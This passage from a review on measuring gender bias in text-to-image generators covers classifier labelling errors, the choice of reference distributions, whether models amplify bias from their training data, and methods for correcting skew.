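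In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) derived the same formula and built a correction method on it. To check the method, they paid workers to label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. For one generator, a classifier with roughly 97% accuracy gave an estimate that was off by 4.98% of the true share, and the correction reduced this error to 0.62%. If the true share were 60%, the error would fall from about three percentage points to less than half a point.

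An error of three points hardly matters when a generator draws men 95% of the time, but it matters more when researchers are testing whether a new method has made a generator slightly fairer. Teo and colleagues point to three earlier papers that reported relative improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, all smaller than the measurement error Teo's team found.

### Software compared with human labels

Lyu, Yang and colleagues compared seven labelling tools with human judgement in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (January 2025). They wrote 100 prompts about professions, personalities, activities, objects and places, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each made 20 pictures per prompt, 6,000 in total. Two people labelled every picture independently and agreed closely,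 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On average, the annotators could not judge gender in 12.48% of the pictures, because these pictures showed several people, nobody, a blurred face or someone's back. The share was 18.3% for Stable Diffusion XL, 11.95% for Dreamlike and 7.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.

Vandewiele and colleagues asked for portraits and had almost no unusable pictures. The newer models they tested generated people with strongly marked sex characteristics. They also took a majority vote when a surgical mask made a picture ambiguous, whereas Lyu and colleagues classed a picture as unusable if their annotators couldn't agree.

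A tool's handling of unusable pictures can change the result considerably. Women appeared in about 16% of Stable Diffusion XL's clear pictures. That share would rise to 22% if a tool also labelled the unusable pictures and split them evenly between women and men, or fall to 13% if it labelled them all as men.

The table shows how each tool performed. The last column applies the error formula to a set of clear pictures, half of them of women. CLIP-Prob discards a picture if it finds no face or if CLIP is less than 90% confident. CLIP-Uncertain adds a caption for a person of uncertain gender. Lyu and colleagues built CLIP-Enhance after testing the other seven tools.

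| Tool | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Clear pictures kept | Unusable pictures removed | Half women would read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 100% | 0% | 46% |
| CLIP-Prob | 94.3% | 99.7% | 19.1% | 98.1% | 47% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 37.4% | 96.5% | 66.2% | 45.1% | 20% |
| BLIP-2 (question answering) | 88.3% | 98.8% | 63.7% | 38.3% | 45% |
| Face++ (face classifier) | 77.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% | 39% |
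| MiVOLO (face and body classifier) | 81.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 15.0% | 41% |
| FairFace (face classifier) | 88.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 71.6% | 45% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 92.4% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 82.9% | 47% |

Every tool mislabelled a larger share of women than of men, so each would make a balanced generator look biased towards men. Face++, one of the products in Gender Shades, would label 39% of a half-female set as women, an error about as large as that of IBM's 2017 classifier in the example above. Face++ also returned no results for Stable Diffusion 3.

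Accurate labels do not guarantee an accurate audit. CLIP-Prob had the highest accuracy for both women and men, but it discarded four-fifths of the clear pictures. Lyu and colleagues scored each generator by dividing the difference between the number of men and women for each prompt by their total, then averaging over the prompts. A prompt that produces fifteen men and five women, for example, scores 0.5. CLIP-Prob overestimated the score of one generator, Dreamlike, by 26.95%.

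This may be partly because CLIP-Prob left only three or four pictures per prompt. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.18 by chance with 20 pictures per prompt, but about 0.38 with four. The pictures that CLIP classifies with the most confidence may also be the most stereotyped.

A good overall score can also hide errors. MiVOLO's scores for the three generators were within 3% of the scores from human labels, closer than those of any other existing tool. But for individual prompts on Dreamlike, its estimate of the gender balance was off by an average of about ten percentage points. These errors went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out in the overall score. An auditor could use MiVOLO to rank those three generators but should be wary of its estimates for individual occupations, such as lawyers or nurses.

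CLIP-Enhance avoids some of these problems by dividing the work. One program removes pictures without a clear face, another removes pictures with several prominent people and crops the rest, and CLIP then labels the person. Its overall scores were within 1.23% of the human scores. But Lyu and colleagues tested it on the same pictures that had revealed the other tools' weaknesses, so it may do less well on new ones.

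### Why the error rates must come from generated pictures

The accuracy that a developer reports for real photographs could mislead auditors who use it to correct their results. In *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, Cho, Zala and Bansal report that BLIP-2 was 82.38% accurate on Adience, a collection of real photos, but matched a human expert on 99.2% of generated pictures. The expert skipped unclear pictures, which made the second test easier.

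Suppose BLIP-2 labels 30% of a generator's pictures as women. If it mislabels 0.8% of women and 0.8% of men, the corrected share is still about 30%. An auditor who instead used the error rate from Adience for both groups would wrongly adjust the share to 19%.

The difference can also go the other way. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) generated pictures from prompts that stated a person's race and gender, cropped them to the face, and ran three classifiers on them. The table gives the share labelled correctly when the prompt included no other description.

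| Classifier | Women, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Men, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Women, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Men, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 76.5% | 100% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

A label counted as "correct" here if it matched the prompt, so if the generator drew a man when the prompt asked for a woman, labelling the image as a man counted as an error. This probably didn't happen often, because FairFace's labels matched the prompt almost every time. Most of DeepFace's errors therefore seem to come from DeepFace rather than the generator. DeepFace was least accurate on Black women, labelling only 32.5% of them correctly in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which resembles the pattern in Gender Shades.

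FairFace labelled at least 96.8% of women correctly in this test but only 88.3% in the test by Lyu and colleagues, whose pictures included whole scenes. Error rates from one set of generated pictures may therefore not apply to another. Error rates from real photographs can sometimes be a better substitute. Teo and colleagues found that CLIP's error rates on celebrity portraits worked well for Stable Diffusion's pictures, but their prompts asked for photos of faces, so the generated pictures were similar to the portraits.

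The safest approach is to label a sample of the audit's own pictures by hand. To measure an error rate of around 10% for women to within five percentage points, an auditor needs about 140 pictures of women. If women appear in only a tenth of the pictures, the auditor would need to label about 1,400 randomly chosen pictures.

Gupta and Brown checked far fewer pictures. They used DeepFace to label their pictures, and one of them reviewed a random sample of 50 and agreed with DeepFace on 48. They acknowledge that the check was small, but argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain away their finding that 76.4% of the pictures showed men.

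The results from Doh and colleagues make such an error less implausible. DeepFace labelled 77.3% of Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures as men, which leaves 22.7% women. Correcting this with the error rates in the table gives:

(0.227 − 0.004) ÷ (0.511 − 0.004) ≈ 0.44

The share of men would then be 56%. At the same error rates, DeepFace would label 49% of women as men in a set of pictures showing only women. It labelled 41% of that model's nurses as men, so all of those nurses may have been women.

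The 50-image check is evidence against errors that frequent. If DeepFace had been that inaccurate throughout the audit, the reviewer should have disagreed with it on about 11 pictures, but they disagreed on only two. Two disagreements in 50 are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. If all of those errors were women labelled as men, the overall share of men would fall from 76.4% to about 63%, which is still a clear majority.

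The more surprising finding, that men outnumber women even in occupations associated with women, is much less certain. An error rate of 14% would reduce the share of men in those occupations from 57.6% to about 44%. The sample probably included only about 25 pictures from those occupations, including two or three of nurses.

Gupta and Brown also report that every picture had a detectable face, but they ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no face. Some labels may therefore belong to pictures a person would have discarded.

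### Perceived gender and its critics

Unlike a photographed person, a generated figure has only an appearance, with no gender identity that a label could contradict. Dong and Wang conclude that software cannot misgender a generated figure, because there is no one to insult and no one who could correct the label. An auditor can measure only perceived gender, meaning the gender viewers attribute to the figure.

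This makes the auditor's task easier in one way than it was in Gender Shades. Although viewers cannot determine a parliamentarian's gender by looking, they can decide whether a generated figure looks like a woman to them.

Some objections to gender labelling apply even when the person pictured isn't real. One is that using only two labels erases non-binary people. Wu and colleagues found that most studies of image generators considered only women and men. Such a study could give the same score to a generator that often draws androgynous people and one that never does.

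Adding a third label doesn't solve the problem, because non-binary people have no single look. Dong and Wang describe a study that labeled films "androgynous" both when people of several genders were on screen and when the software's classification was uncertain. Uncertainty about someone's gender, whether in a viewer's judgment or a program's output, is a poor measure of whether non-binary people appear.

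Another objection is that labelling rewards stereotyped looks. Doh and colleagues found evidence for this when they added descriptions to their prompts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of "happy" women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. In the newer model, the "unhappy" women also looked older and less groomed and wore no make-up, and DeepFace labelled only 9.7% of them correctly. At the older model's rates, DeepFace would label about 34% of a half-female set as women if everyone looked happy, and about 6% if everyone looked unhappy. A developer could therefore improve the score by making the generated women more conventionally attractive, without generating more of them.

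Defenders of measuring perceived gender reply that viewers respond to perceived gender. If nearly all the surgeons in a set of pictures look like men, viewers see a profession of men, even though the figures have no gender identity. Dong and Wang accept this argument for what the writer Julia Serano calls traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, but not for what she calls oppositional sexism, which targets people who do not conform to gender norms. A count of apparent women and men can validly measure traditional sexism, but it provides little information about oppositional sexism and may contribute to it by making gender classification seem normal.

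They therefore recommend labelling gender only when it brings a benefit auditors can't get another way. Auditors should say exactly what the label means, such as "perceived gender based on" a particular kind of picture, and report totals rather than conclusions about individuals. Where possible, they should average the software's continuous scores instead of converting each one to a category. This gives better totals only if the scores match how often people would apply each label.

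The reply about viewers answers only part of the criticism. Most viewers would presumably still recognise an older woman without make-up as a woman, so software that labels her as a man fails to measure perceived gender. Better tools and hand-labelled samples can reduce that error, but a count of women and men would still not show how a generator depicts non-binary people. An auditor who wants to know that could ask for non-binary people explicitly in the prompt and have non-binary people judge the pictures.

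## Choosing what the output should be compared with

Even after labelling every picture correctly, an auditor needs something to compare the gender counts with. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a CEO" has no known identities or list of applicants to check against, so the older audits give less guidance on this choice than on any other part of the audit.

### Why there is no impact ratio for a CEO

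Suppose a prompt produces 10 pictures of women and 90 of men. We can't calculate an impact ratio from these counts, because it also requires the number of women and men who applied, and an image generator has no applicants.

An auditor could divide 10 by 90 anyway and report a ratio of 0.11. That would be an impact ratio only if equal numbers of women and men had applied. For an imaginary pool with any other mix, the calculation is:

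ratio = (women drawn ÷ men drawn) ÷ (women in the pool ÷ men in the pool)

In the US workforce data that Gupta and Brown use, 31% of chief executives are women. If the auditor assumes a pool with that mix, and 10 of the 100 pictures show women, the ratio is (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (31 ÷ 69) ≈ 0.25. For the same 100 pictures, a pool with 10% women gives a ratio of exactly 1, and a pool with 5% women gives about 2.1, which would count as a bias against men. Because the ratio depends on the pool the auditor assumes, it is clearer to state that assumption as a reference distribution, the gender balance with which the auditor compares the output share.

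### The candidates

Equal shares are the most common choice. In the catalogue by Luna and colleagues, about half of the 28 methods that begin by labelling gender compare women's share with men's or with an even split, and only four compare the pictures with real-world proportions. An even split needs no data on real-world proportions, and it works for prompts such as "a person" or "someone cooking", which have no corresponding workforce.

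*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) also makes a moral argument for an equal split between women and men. Each group makes up about half the population, which supports equal representation, especially in well-paid and leading jobs. The paper adds that this argument doesn't extend to every group, since showing as many transgender as cisgender people would match neither society nor an obvious goal, even for someone who wants equal rights for both. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for making generated people more varied, has targets of 50% women and 50% people with glasses. The glasses target is a sensible way to test whether the method can reach a set proportion, but few people would call a generator unfair for missing it.

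Anyone can look up national workforce figures, and using them keeps an auditor from calling a generator biased merely because most of its firefighters are men, when 92% of American firefighters are. But a workforce reflects past discrimination as well as people's choices, and a generator that copies it exactly gets a perfect score. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) found that even by this standard, DALL-E 2 came within 5% of the US figure for women in only eight of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in only seven.

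Comparing the output with the training data shows whether the model added any skew of its own, which helps a developer decide whether to work on the model or the data. It is a poor test of fairness, because a model that faithfully reproduces very skewed data would pass. Outsiders also can't make this comparison for most commercial products, because they can't see the training data.

Comparing a generator's output with image search results shows whether the generator is worse than the tool people would otherwise have used. Naik and Nushi summarise earlier audits of image search, which found a mild skew: an occupation with 50% women in the US workforce would have about 45% in the search results. The generators they tested were much more skewed. Almost none of DALL-E 2's chief executives or computer programmers were women, while almost all of Stable Diffusion's nurses and housekeepers were.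 This comparison helps someone choosing between the two tools, but if the search engine is skewed, a generator that does no worse can still be skewed too.

An auditor can also ask users what they expected to see. On a website built by Klassert and colleagues, people compare pictures from two models and vote on which is less biased, judging the mix of people against society's expectations. The votes agreed only partly with the standard measures. Many people expect a surgeon to be a man, so a generator could score well by repeating the stereotype that the audit was meant to detect. Even so, users' expectations seem a natural standard for a product meant to carry out their requests.

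The last option is to set no target and ask only for variety. One method in the catalogue by Luna and colleagues uses entropy, which for two genders is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of women. Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 at an even split, so an auditor who rewards the highest score is still comparing the output with equal shares. An auditor who only sets a minimum, such as 0.5, accepts anything from about 11% to 89% women. Entropy also doesn't show which gender is the majority. American social workers are 82% women, which gives a score of 0.68. A generator that draws 22% women scores 0.76, so it looks more varied than the real profession even though it shows a mostly female profession as mostly male.

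### Three occupations and a nurse

That generator is Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gupta and Brown compared its output for every occupation with both an even gender split and the US workforce, so readers can see when the choice of comparison matters. The table adds a hypothetical model that draws every nurse as a woman. Distances are in percentage points.

| Occupation and model | Women in the images | Distance from 50% | Women in the US workforce | Distance from the workforce |
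|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social worker, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22% | 28 | 82% | 60 |
| Social worker, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 55% | 5 | 82% | 27 |
| Scientist, all four versions | 1–18% | 32–49 | 48% | 30–47 |
| Cleaner, as a janitor | 8–20% | 30–42 | 29% | 9–21 |
| Cleaner, both categories combined | 8–20% | 30–42 | 46% | 26–38 |
| Cleaner, as a housekeeper | 8–20% | 30–42 | 89% | 69–81 |
| Nurse, hypothetical model | 100% | 50 | 87% | 13 |

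Gupta and Brown give the first gap as 62 points, but 82 minus 22 is 60. Their output shares also depend on labels from the software DeepFace, which may have mistaken many women for men. The table is therefore better evidence of how the choice of reference changes the measured gap than of how biased the models are.

Women make up 55% of the social workers in the newer model's images. The model nearly passes a test for equal shares of women and men, but it clearly fails a test of whether the images match the profession, because the share of women is a third lower than among real social workers.

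The right comparison for "scientist" depends on the field, because the word covers many. The scientific workforce as a whole is close to an even split, and both references give nearly the same answer for it. But according to Gupta and Brown, women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. A model that draws 18% women is therefore only two points off if the people in its pictures look like physicists, but 57 points off if they look like psychologists.

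Cleaners are hard to benchmark because official American statistics count janitors and building cleaners separately from maids and housekeepers, and the two groups have very different gender balances. Gupta and Brown's combined figure of 46% implies that janitors are about 72% of the total. As they note, the models drew too few women whichever figure one uses, but the gap ranges from 9 points to 81, and an auditor can't tell from the word "cleaner" which gap to report.

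If an image generator draws only women as nurses, its output is 50 points from an even split but only 13 points from the American workforce, where 13% of nurses are men. An auditor using workforce figures might therefore rank this model above one that draws 70% women, which is 17 points from the workforce. A reader who sees only the 13-point gap could easily miss that the model draws no men at all. The example is realistic, since all six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested drew only women as nurses.

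Whether a model has improved can also depend on the reference. Women made up 12–20% of the pilots drawn by earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and 2% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown call this a regression, and it is one if the goal is an even split. But only 9% of American pilots are women. Compared with that figure, the earlier versions overrepresented women by 3 to 11 percentage points and the new one underrepresents them by 7, so it is hard to say which is worse.

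Gupta and Brown report that women's average shortfall against the workforce shrank from 27.1 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 20.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while the average distance from an even split barely changed (28.9 and 29.1). The two comparisons give different results partly because the shortfall is averaged with its plus or minus sign, so too many women in one job cancels too few in another. Women average about 50% across the workforce figures for the 20 occupations, so a generator that drew exactly half women for every job would have an average shortfall of almost zero, despite drawing 46 points too many women as construction workers and 45 too few as preschool teachers. Averaging the distances without their signs avoids this cancellation.

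### How close is close enough

Choosing a reference doesn't settle how far a generator's output may differ from it, and most studies set no limit. Smith and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell noise from real bias without an allowance for chance.

A fixed band, such as the 5% that Naik and Nushi used, is at least explicit, but it has to suit the number of pictures. If a generator draws women half the time, the share of women in a sample of 100 pictures will still differ from 50% by more than five points in over a quarter of tests.

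Klassert and colleagues instead compared each model with a "random" baseline, whose shares vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Such shares are about 0.08 away from 0.5 on average. No model reached the baseline. DALL-E 3 came closest with 0.195, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381. But the audit used four pictures per prompt, and with one person in each, even a perfectly balanced generator would be about 0.19 away on average, because it would often draw three women and a man, or four men. If Klassert and colleagues scored each prompt separately, DALL-E 3 may have been about as balanced as their test could show. This is less clear for their group prompts, because chance has less effect on the shares when pictures contain more faces.

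### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

Writers often say that image generators "amplify" bias, meaning that the output is more skewed toward a stereotype than some baseline, but they don't always specify the baseline. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) object in *How I Met Your Bias* that comparing pictures with workforce statistics cannot show whether a model exaggerated the skew in its training data or just copied it.

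Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison with the training data directly. They could do so because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned from LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 random training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. They then generated 500 pictures with each of four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used CLIP to label gender in both sets. Their measure of amplification for one occupation is:

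A = | G − 50 | − | T − 50 |

A measures how much further the percentage of women is from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, those distances are 25 and 40 points, so A is 15 points. The average across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model seems to have made the stereotypes considerably worse.

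However, almost 60% of the captions stated a gender, while the test prompts did not. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and captions in the training data did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. So a search for every caption with the word "mechanic" turns up many that say "female mechanic". In the engineer example, women appear in 40% of the pictures whose captions state a gender and 10% of the rest. The model drew 10% women from a prompt without a gender, which matches their share of the training pictures whose captions also lacked one.

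There were other mismatches. The word "president" in a caption might refer to the head of a company or a basketball team, but the model took it to mean a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more and more like the prompts:

| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 |
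| Only captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, but only captions that state no gender | 2.05 |

The 0.68 is the least informative of these figures, because many of those prompts specified a gender and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 is a better guide to what the model adds on its own, and it is about a sixth of the original estimate, though still above zero. Results also varied by prompt. With both restrictions, amplification fell to 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but remained at 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the remaining amplification.

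This explains the skew but doesn't remove it. Most people type short prompts with no gender, as the auditors did, so they still get 10% women from a model whose training data had 25% women among its engineers. Whether that counts as amplification depends on whether the output should be compared with all the engineers in the data or only those whose captions resemble the prompt. A developer looking for a fault in the model needs the comparison with similar captions, while a user who wants to know how the pictures differ from the web images used in training may prefer the comparison with all engineers.

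Later tests mostly support the view that models add little bias of their own. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of captions by training models that take no text. They ran the same classifier on celebrity photos and on 10,000 generated faces. The share of faces with each attribute differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points across a group of clear-cut attributes that included being male. However, the models learned only one narrow type of picture, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the result may not hold elsewhere. They call the earlier evidence inconclusive because Felix Friedrich and colleagues found amplification when they matched training pictures to prompts by similarity instead of by keyword.

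*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tested the link on a far larger scale, with gender labels for nearly 200 million people in the data. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers compared women's share of the training pictures with their share of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated. A straight line through the results accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. This is good evidence that the data shape the output, but it doesn't show whether the model amplifies imbalances in the data, because the points would still lie on a perfectly straight line if a model doubled every distance from 50%.

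Roos and colleagues found that a single model can either weaken or amplify the bias in its training data, depending on its settings. They trained the model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. They then varied the guidance scale, which controls how closely the model follows its instructions. The pictures fitted the pattern less often than the training data did when guidance was low, and more often when it was high. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing only the number of steps used to remove noise moved the share of lawyers who fitted the male stereotype between 94.9% and 98.7%. Auditors who claim that a model amplifies the bias in its training data therefore need to report the settings as well as the captions.

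*Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) concludes that generators amplify gender bias. But it measures how bias changes from text to picture inside the system, so its finding does not contradict Seshadri and colleagues' finding.

### Mirror the world or correct it?

No measurement can tell an auditor which reference is right, because people disagree about what the pictures are for.

Some people want a generator to show the world as it is. Gupta and Brown advise auditors to compare outputs with "demographic ground truth", since a test against an even split would miss the gap for social workers. A picture in a news story or textbook partly suggests what the job looks like, and it is reasonable to want that suggestion to be true. Mirroring the world is hard, though, because a user usually sees only a few pictures. If 31% of the chief executives a generator draws are women, 23% of users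 who ask for four pictures will see only men, compared with about 6% under an even split.

Others want the output to show the world as it might be. If pictures affect who seems to belong in a job, as some experiments on viewers suggest, then copying today's workforce helps to preserve it. Balestri argues that a picture made from a neutral prompt is already a normative statement about who counts as the default person, so developers make this choice even when they leave the output uncorrected. The usual objection is that correction can produce false pictures, as when in 2024 Google's Gemini drew Black soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. This objection is strong for prompts about a particular time and place, where facts limit who could have been there, but much weaker for "a photo of a surgeon", since a surgeon can be a woman.

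A third proposal is to let users decide. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user picks a target, such as equal shares or real-world statistics, and the auditor checks the pictures against it. A declared target helps auditing because it gives the test something like a correct answer again. The proposal helps less with the many people who will never touch the setting, because somebody still has to choose the default.

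Leaving the choice to users also assumes that the generator works equally well for every choice. Naik and Nushi found that, with a few exceptions, pictures were more realistic when the prompt named the gender that the model drew by default for that job. A user who asks for a female chief executive may therefore get a worse picture than a user who asks for a male one. An auditor can test for this without a reference distribution by comparing the quality of the pictures of women and men. Smith and colleagues treat equal quality as a separate kind of fairness, which people on all sides of this dispute could accept.

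### Whose workforce?

Anyone who wants the output to mirror the real world also has to say which part of the world. Audits have mostly used American figures, because the US government publishes detailed statistics and many of the researchers work in the US. Klassert and colleagues instead compared five models with German employment statistics and, unlike earlier studies that used American data, found no increase in bias. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men than the German figures show. The change of country may not fully explain the different result, because they also tested newer models and could match their 151 occupations only roughly to the German categories.

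Inferring the country from the language of the prompt works badly for English or Spanish, which people use in many countries with different workforces. Current models also don't reliably make this inference. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of generated faces, found that some Chinese models did not reflect China's population even when the prompts were in Chinese.

Using a world average as the target still requires deciding how to weight each country. If one country has a million doctors, 25% of them women, and another has 200,000, 75% of them women, counting every doctor equally gives 33% women, while counting every country equally gives 50%. The first figure is far from the smaller country's 75%, and the second matches neither country. If the developer instead set the target by each user's location, the same prompt would have a different target in each country, and an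 auditor who tested from only one country would check only that country's target.

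## Where the disparities come from and how they are corrected

A correction that worked for face analysis or hiring will help with an image generator only if the cause is the same.

In face analysis, a main suspected cause is training data with too few images of some groups. Balestri attributes the errors that Gender Shades reported partly to such an imbalance, although the companies never disclosed their data. If that is the cause, developers can add photos of the underrepresented group until the software handles that group well. In hiring, the usual explanation is that software learns from past applications or decisions, and that other details stand in for gender, as verbs did in Amazon's tool. Employers can change what the software learns to predict, or remove names and other signals of gender.

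Neither remedy transfers directly to image generators. A classifier mainly needs enough examples, so 10,000 photos of women in a collection of 100,000 photos of surgeons may be plenty for it to learn to label women surgeons correctly. A generator that learns the same collection perfectly will still draw women only about 10% of the time, because it reproduces the collection's proportions. Removing gender from the input can't help either, because a neutral prompt doesn't mention gender.

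### Where a generator picks up its skew

Developers train generators on captioned images from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* examined one large collection and found that about 42% of the people looked like men and 35% like women, with the rest mixed or unclear. The gender balance of the images for a word predicted much of the skew in Stable Diffusion and CLIP, but nobody retrained these models on balanced images to measure how much of it would disappear. The experimental evidence comes from smaller models. For example, Roos and colleagues trained one on a deliberately skewed set of faces, and it learned the skew.

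The prompt then passes through the text encoder. *LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion's encoder places "CEO" closer to pictures of men and "nurse" closer to pictures of women. Across 80 occupations, those with a larger gap tended to have more skewed pictures. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned only the encoder, the pictures became more balanced. This shows that the encoder can control the skew, but not that the skew starts there. Adding "woman" to a prompt also changes the pictures, but that doesn't mean the user's wording caused the bias.

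They also argue that the denoising network amplifies the encoder's bias. The evidence for this is weaker because it covers only six occupations and compares distances between texts with distances between images, which may not be on the same scale.

Many newer generators process the user's prompt with a language model, which follows a built-in instruction, called a system prompt, on how to interpret it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared eight generators and found more demographic skew in the four that use language models. Those four also differ from the others in training data and size, so the comparison can't show whether the language models cause the additional skew.

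Removing the system prompt is a better test of whether it adds gender skew. On a scale from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (the most extreme skew), removing it lowered the gender score of the generator Qwen-Image only from 0.925 to 0.917 and raised SANA 1.5's from 0.906 to 0.916. These figures suggest that the default system prompts add little gender skew to the pictures, although Park and colleagues regard system prompts as an important route for bias.

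The best experimental evidence concerns the guidance scale, because researchers can change that one setting and leave everything else alone. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and guidance exaggerates the difference between them. In simplified form, the effect on the ratio of women to men is:

o(w) = o₀ × (o₁ ÷ o₀)ʷ

Here *o₀* is the ratio when there is no prompt, *o₁* is the ratio with the prompt but no exaggeration, and *w* is the guidance scale. Suppose a model draws 60% women without a prompt, so *o₀* is 1.5, and an even split for "a lawyer", so *o₁* is 1. At a guidance scale of 3, the ratio falls to 0.44, or 31% women, because guidance pushes the pictures away from what the model draws without a prompt, which here is mostly women. The formula assumes that pictures of women and of men fit the prompt equally well, so it predicts the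 direction of the shift better than its size.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found this pattern in real models. For 33 occupations on FLUX.2, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 points across five guidance settings. Higher guidance made the pictures more male in 96.2% of tests on jobs held mostly by men in the US, but more female in only 39.6% of tests on jobs held mostly by women. On Stable Diffusion 3, the two figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%. Shifting the no-prompt prediction towards men reduced the imbalance on both models, as the explanation predicts.

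Other details of denoising also affect bias. Roos and colleagues found that adding randomness during denoising affects bias only in the steps when the biased features take shape. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared accelerated versions of generators, which need fewer steps, with a reference model on 32 occupations. Gender bias rose in the Turbo version but barely changed in the LCM and Lightning versions.

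Developers may also tune a generator to produce pictures that people like, using software called a reward model that predicts human preferences. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, trace gender preferences from human ratings into the reward models trained on them.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how such preferences affect pictures. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw a woman for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise a reward model's score. When they used the reward model ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures of women became pictures of men. In a test whose prompts stated the person's gender, raising the score from another reward model, PickScore, increased the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage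 points for women and 7 for men.

Part of the switch to men could come from the method, since adjusting unusual starting noise may return it to the model's default. The experiment also changed only the noise, not the model. It is good evidence that reward models bias images, but how much preference tuning has added to the skew of any commercial generator is still conjecture.

### Changing the data or the model

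Rebalancing the training data addresses the most obvious cause, but it is expensive, and developers need more women in the pictures whose captions don't state a gender. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Adding thousands of pictures captioned "female mechanic" would raise women's share of the data but might barely change what the model generates for the prompt "a mechanic".

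Researchers have also fine-tuned existing models on small or synthetic datasets with less bias, as *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes. Kim and colleagues measured a related correction on a celebrity face generator, using a separate classifier to guide it towards smiling people. The share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points across guidance settings. Two standard ways of debiasing the classifier, one of which rebalanced its training data, reduced this variation to between 11 and 12 points. When the classifier guided the generator towards blond hair, which has a stronger link with gender, they reduced the variation only from 39.2 points to about 30.

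Fine-tuning towards a target distribution changes the model's weights until neutral prompts give the chosen mix. Its weakness is that developers usually tune and test at one guidance setting. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been balanced this way at a setting of 7.5. When they varied the setting from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women still moved by an average of 19.3 points, which an auditor who tested only the default setting would have missed.

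The paper's own correction, StayFair, adjusts the no-prompt prediction and reduced the movement to 9.4 points with similar image quality. On an ordinary FLUX.2 model at the worst setting, it cut the average distance from an even split from 44.3 to 36.0 points, which still means that on average 86% of the pictures show one gender.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned only the text encoder, which took about a quarter of the training effort of earlier methods. They warn that debiasing can lower image quality, so they used the corrected encoder only in the later denoising steps.

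### Steering and prompt rewriting

Developers can also leave the model's weights alone and intervene each time it makes a picture. Fair Diffusion, an influential early method introduced by Felix Friedrich and colleagues in 2023, adds a randomly chosen instruction about gender to the generation process, so whoever runs the model can set the ratio. Kim and colleagues note that such methods risk visual flaws and unwanted changes to other parts of the picture.

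Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, measured that trade-off. They wrote 1,831 neutral prompts for scenes in which Qwen-Image tended to draw a stereotype. The stereotype concerned gender in 370 of them and traits such as race and profession in the rest. They compared prompt rewriting with steering, which shifts the encoded prompt away from one text, such as "man", and towards another, such as "woman". A language model scored how stereotyped each picture was.

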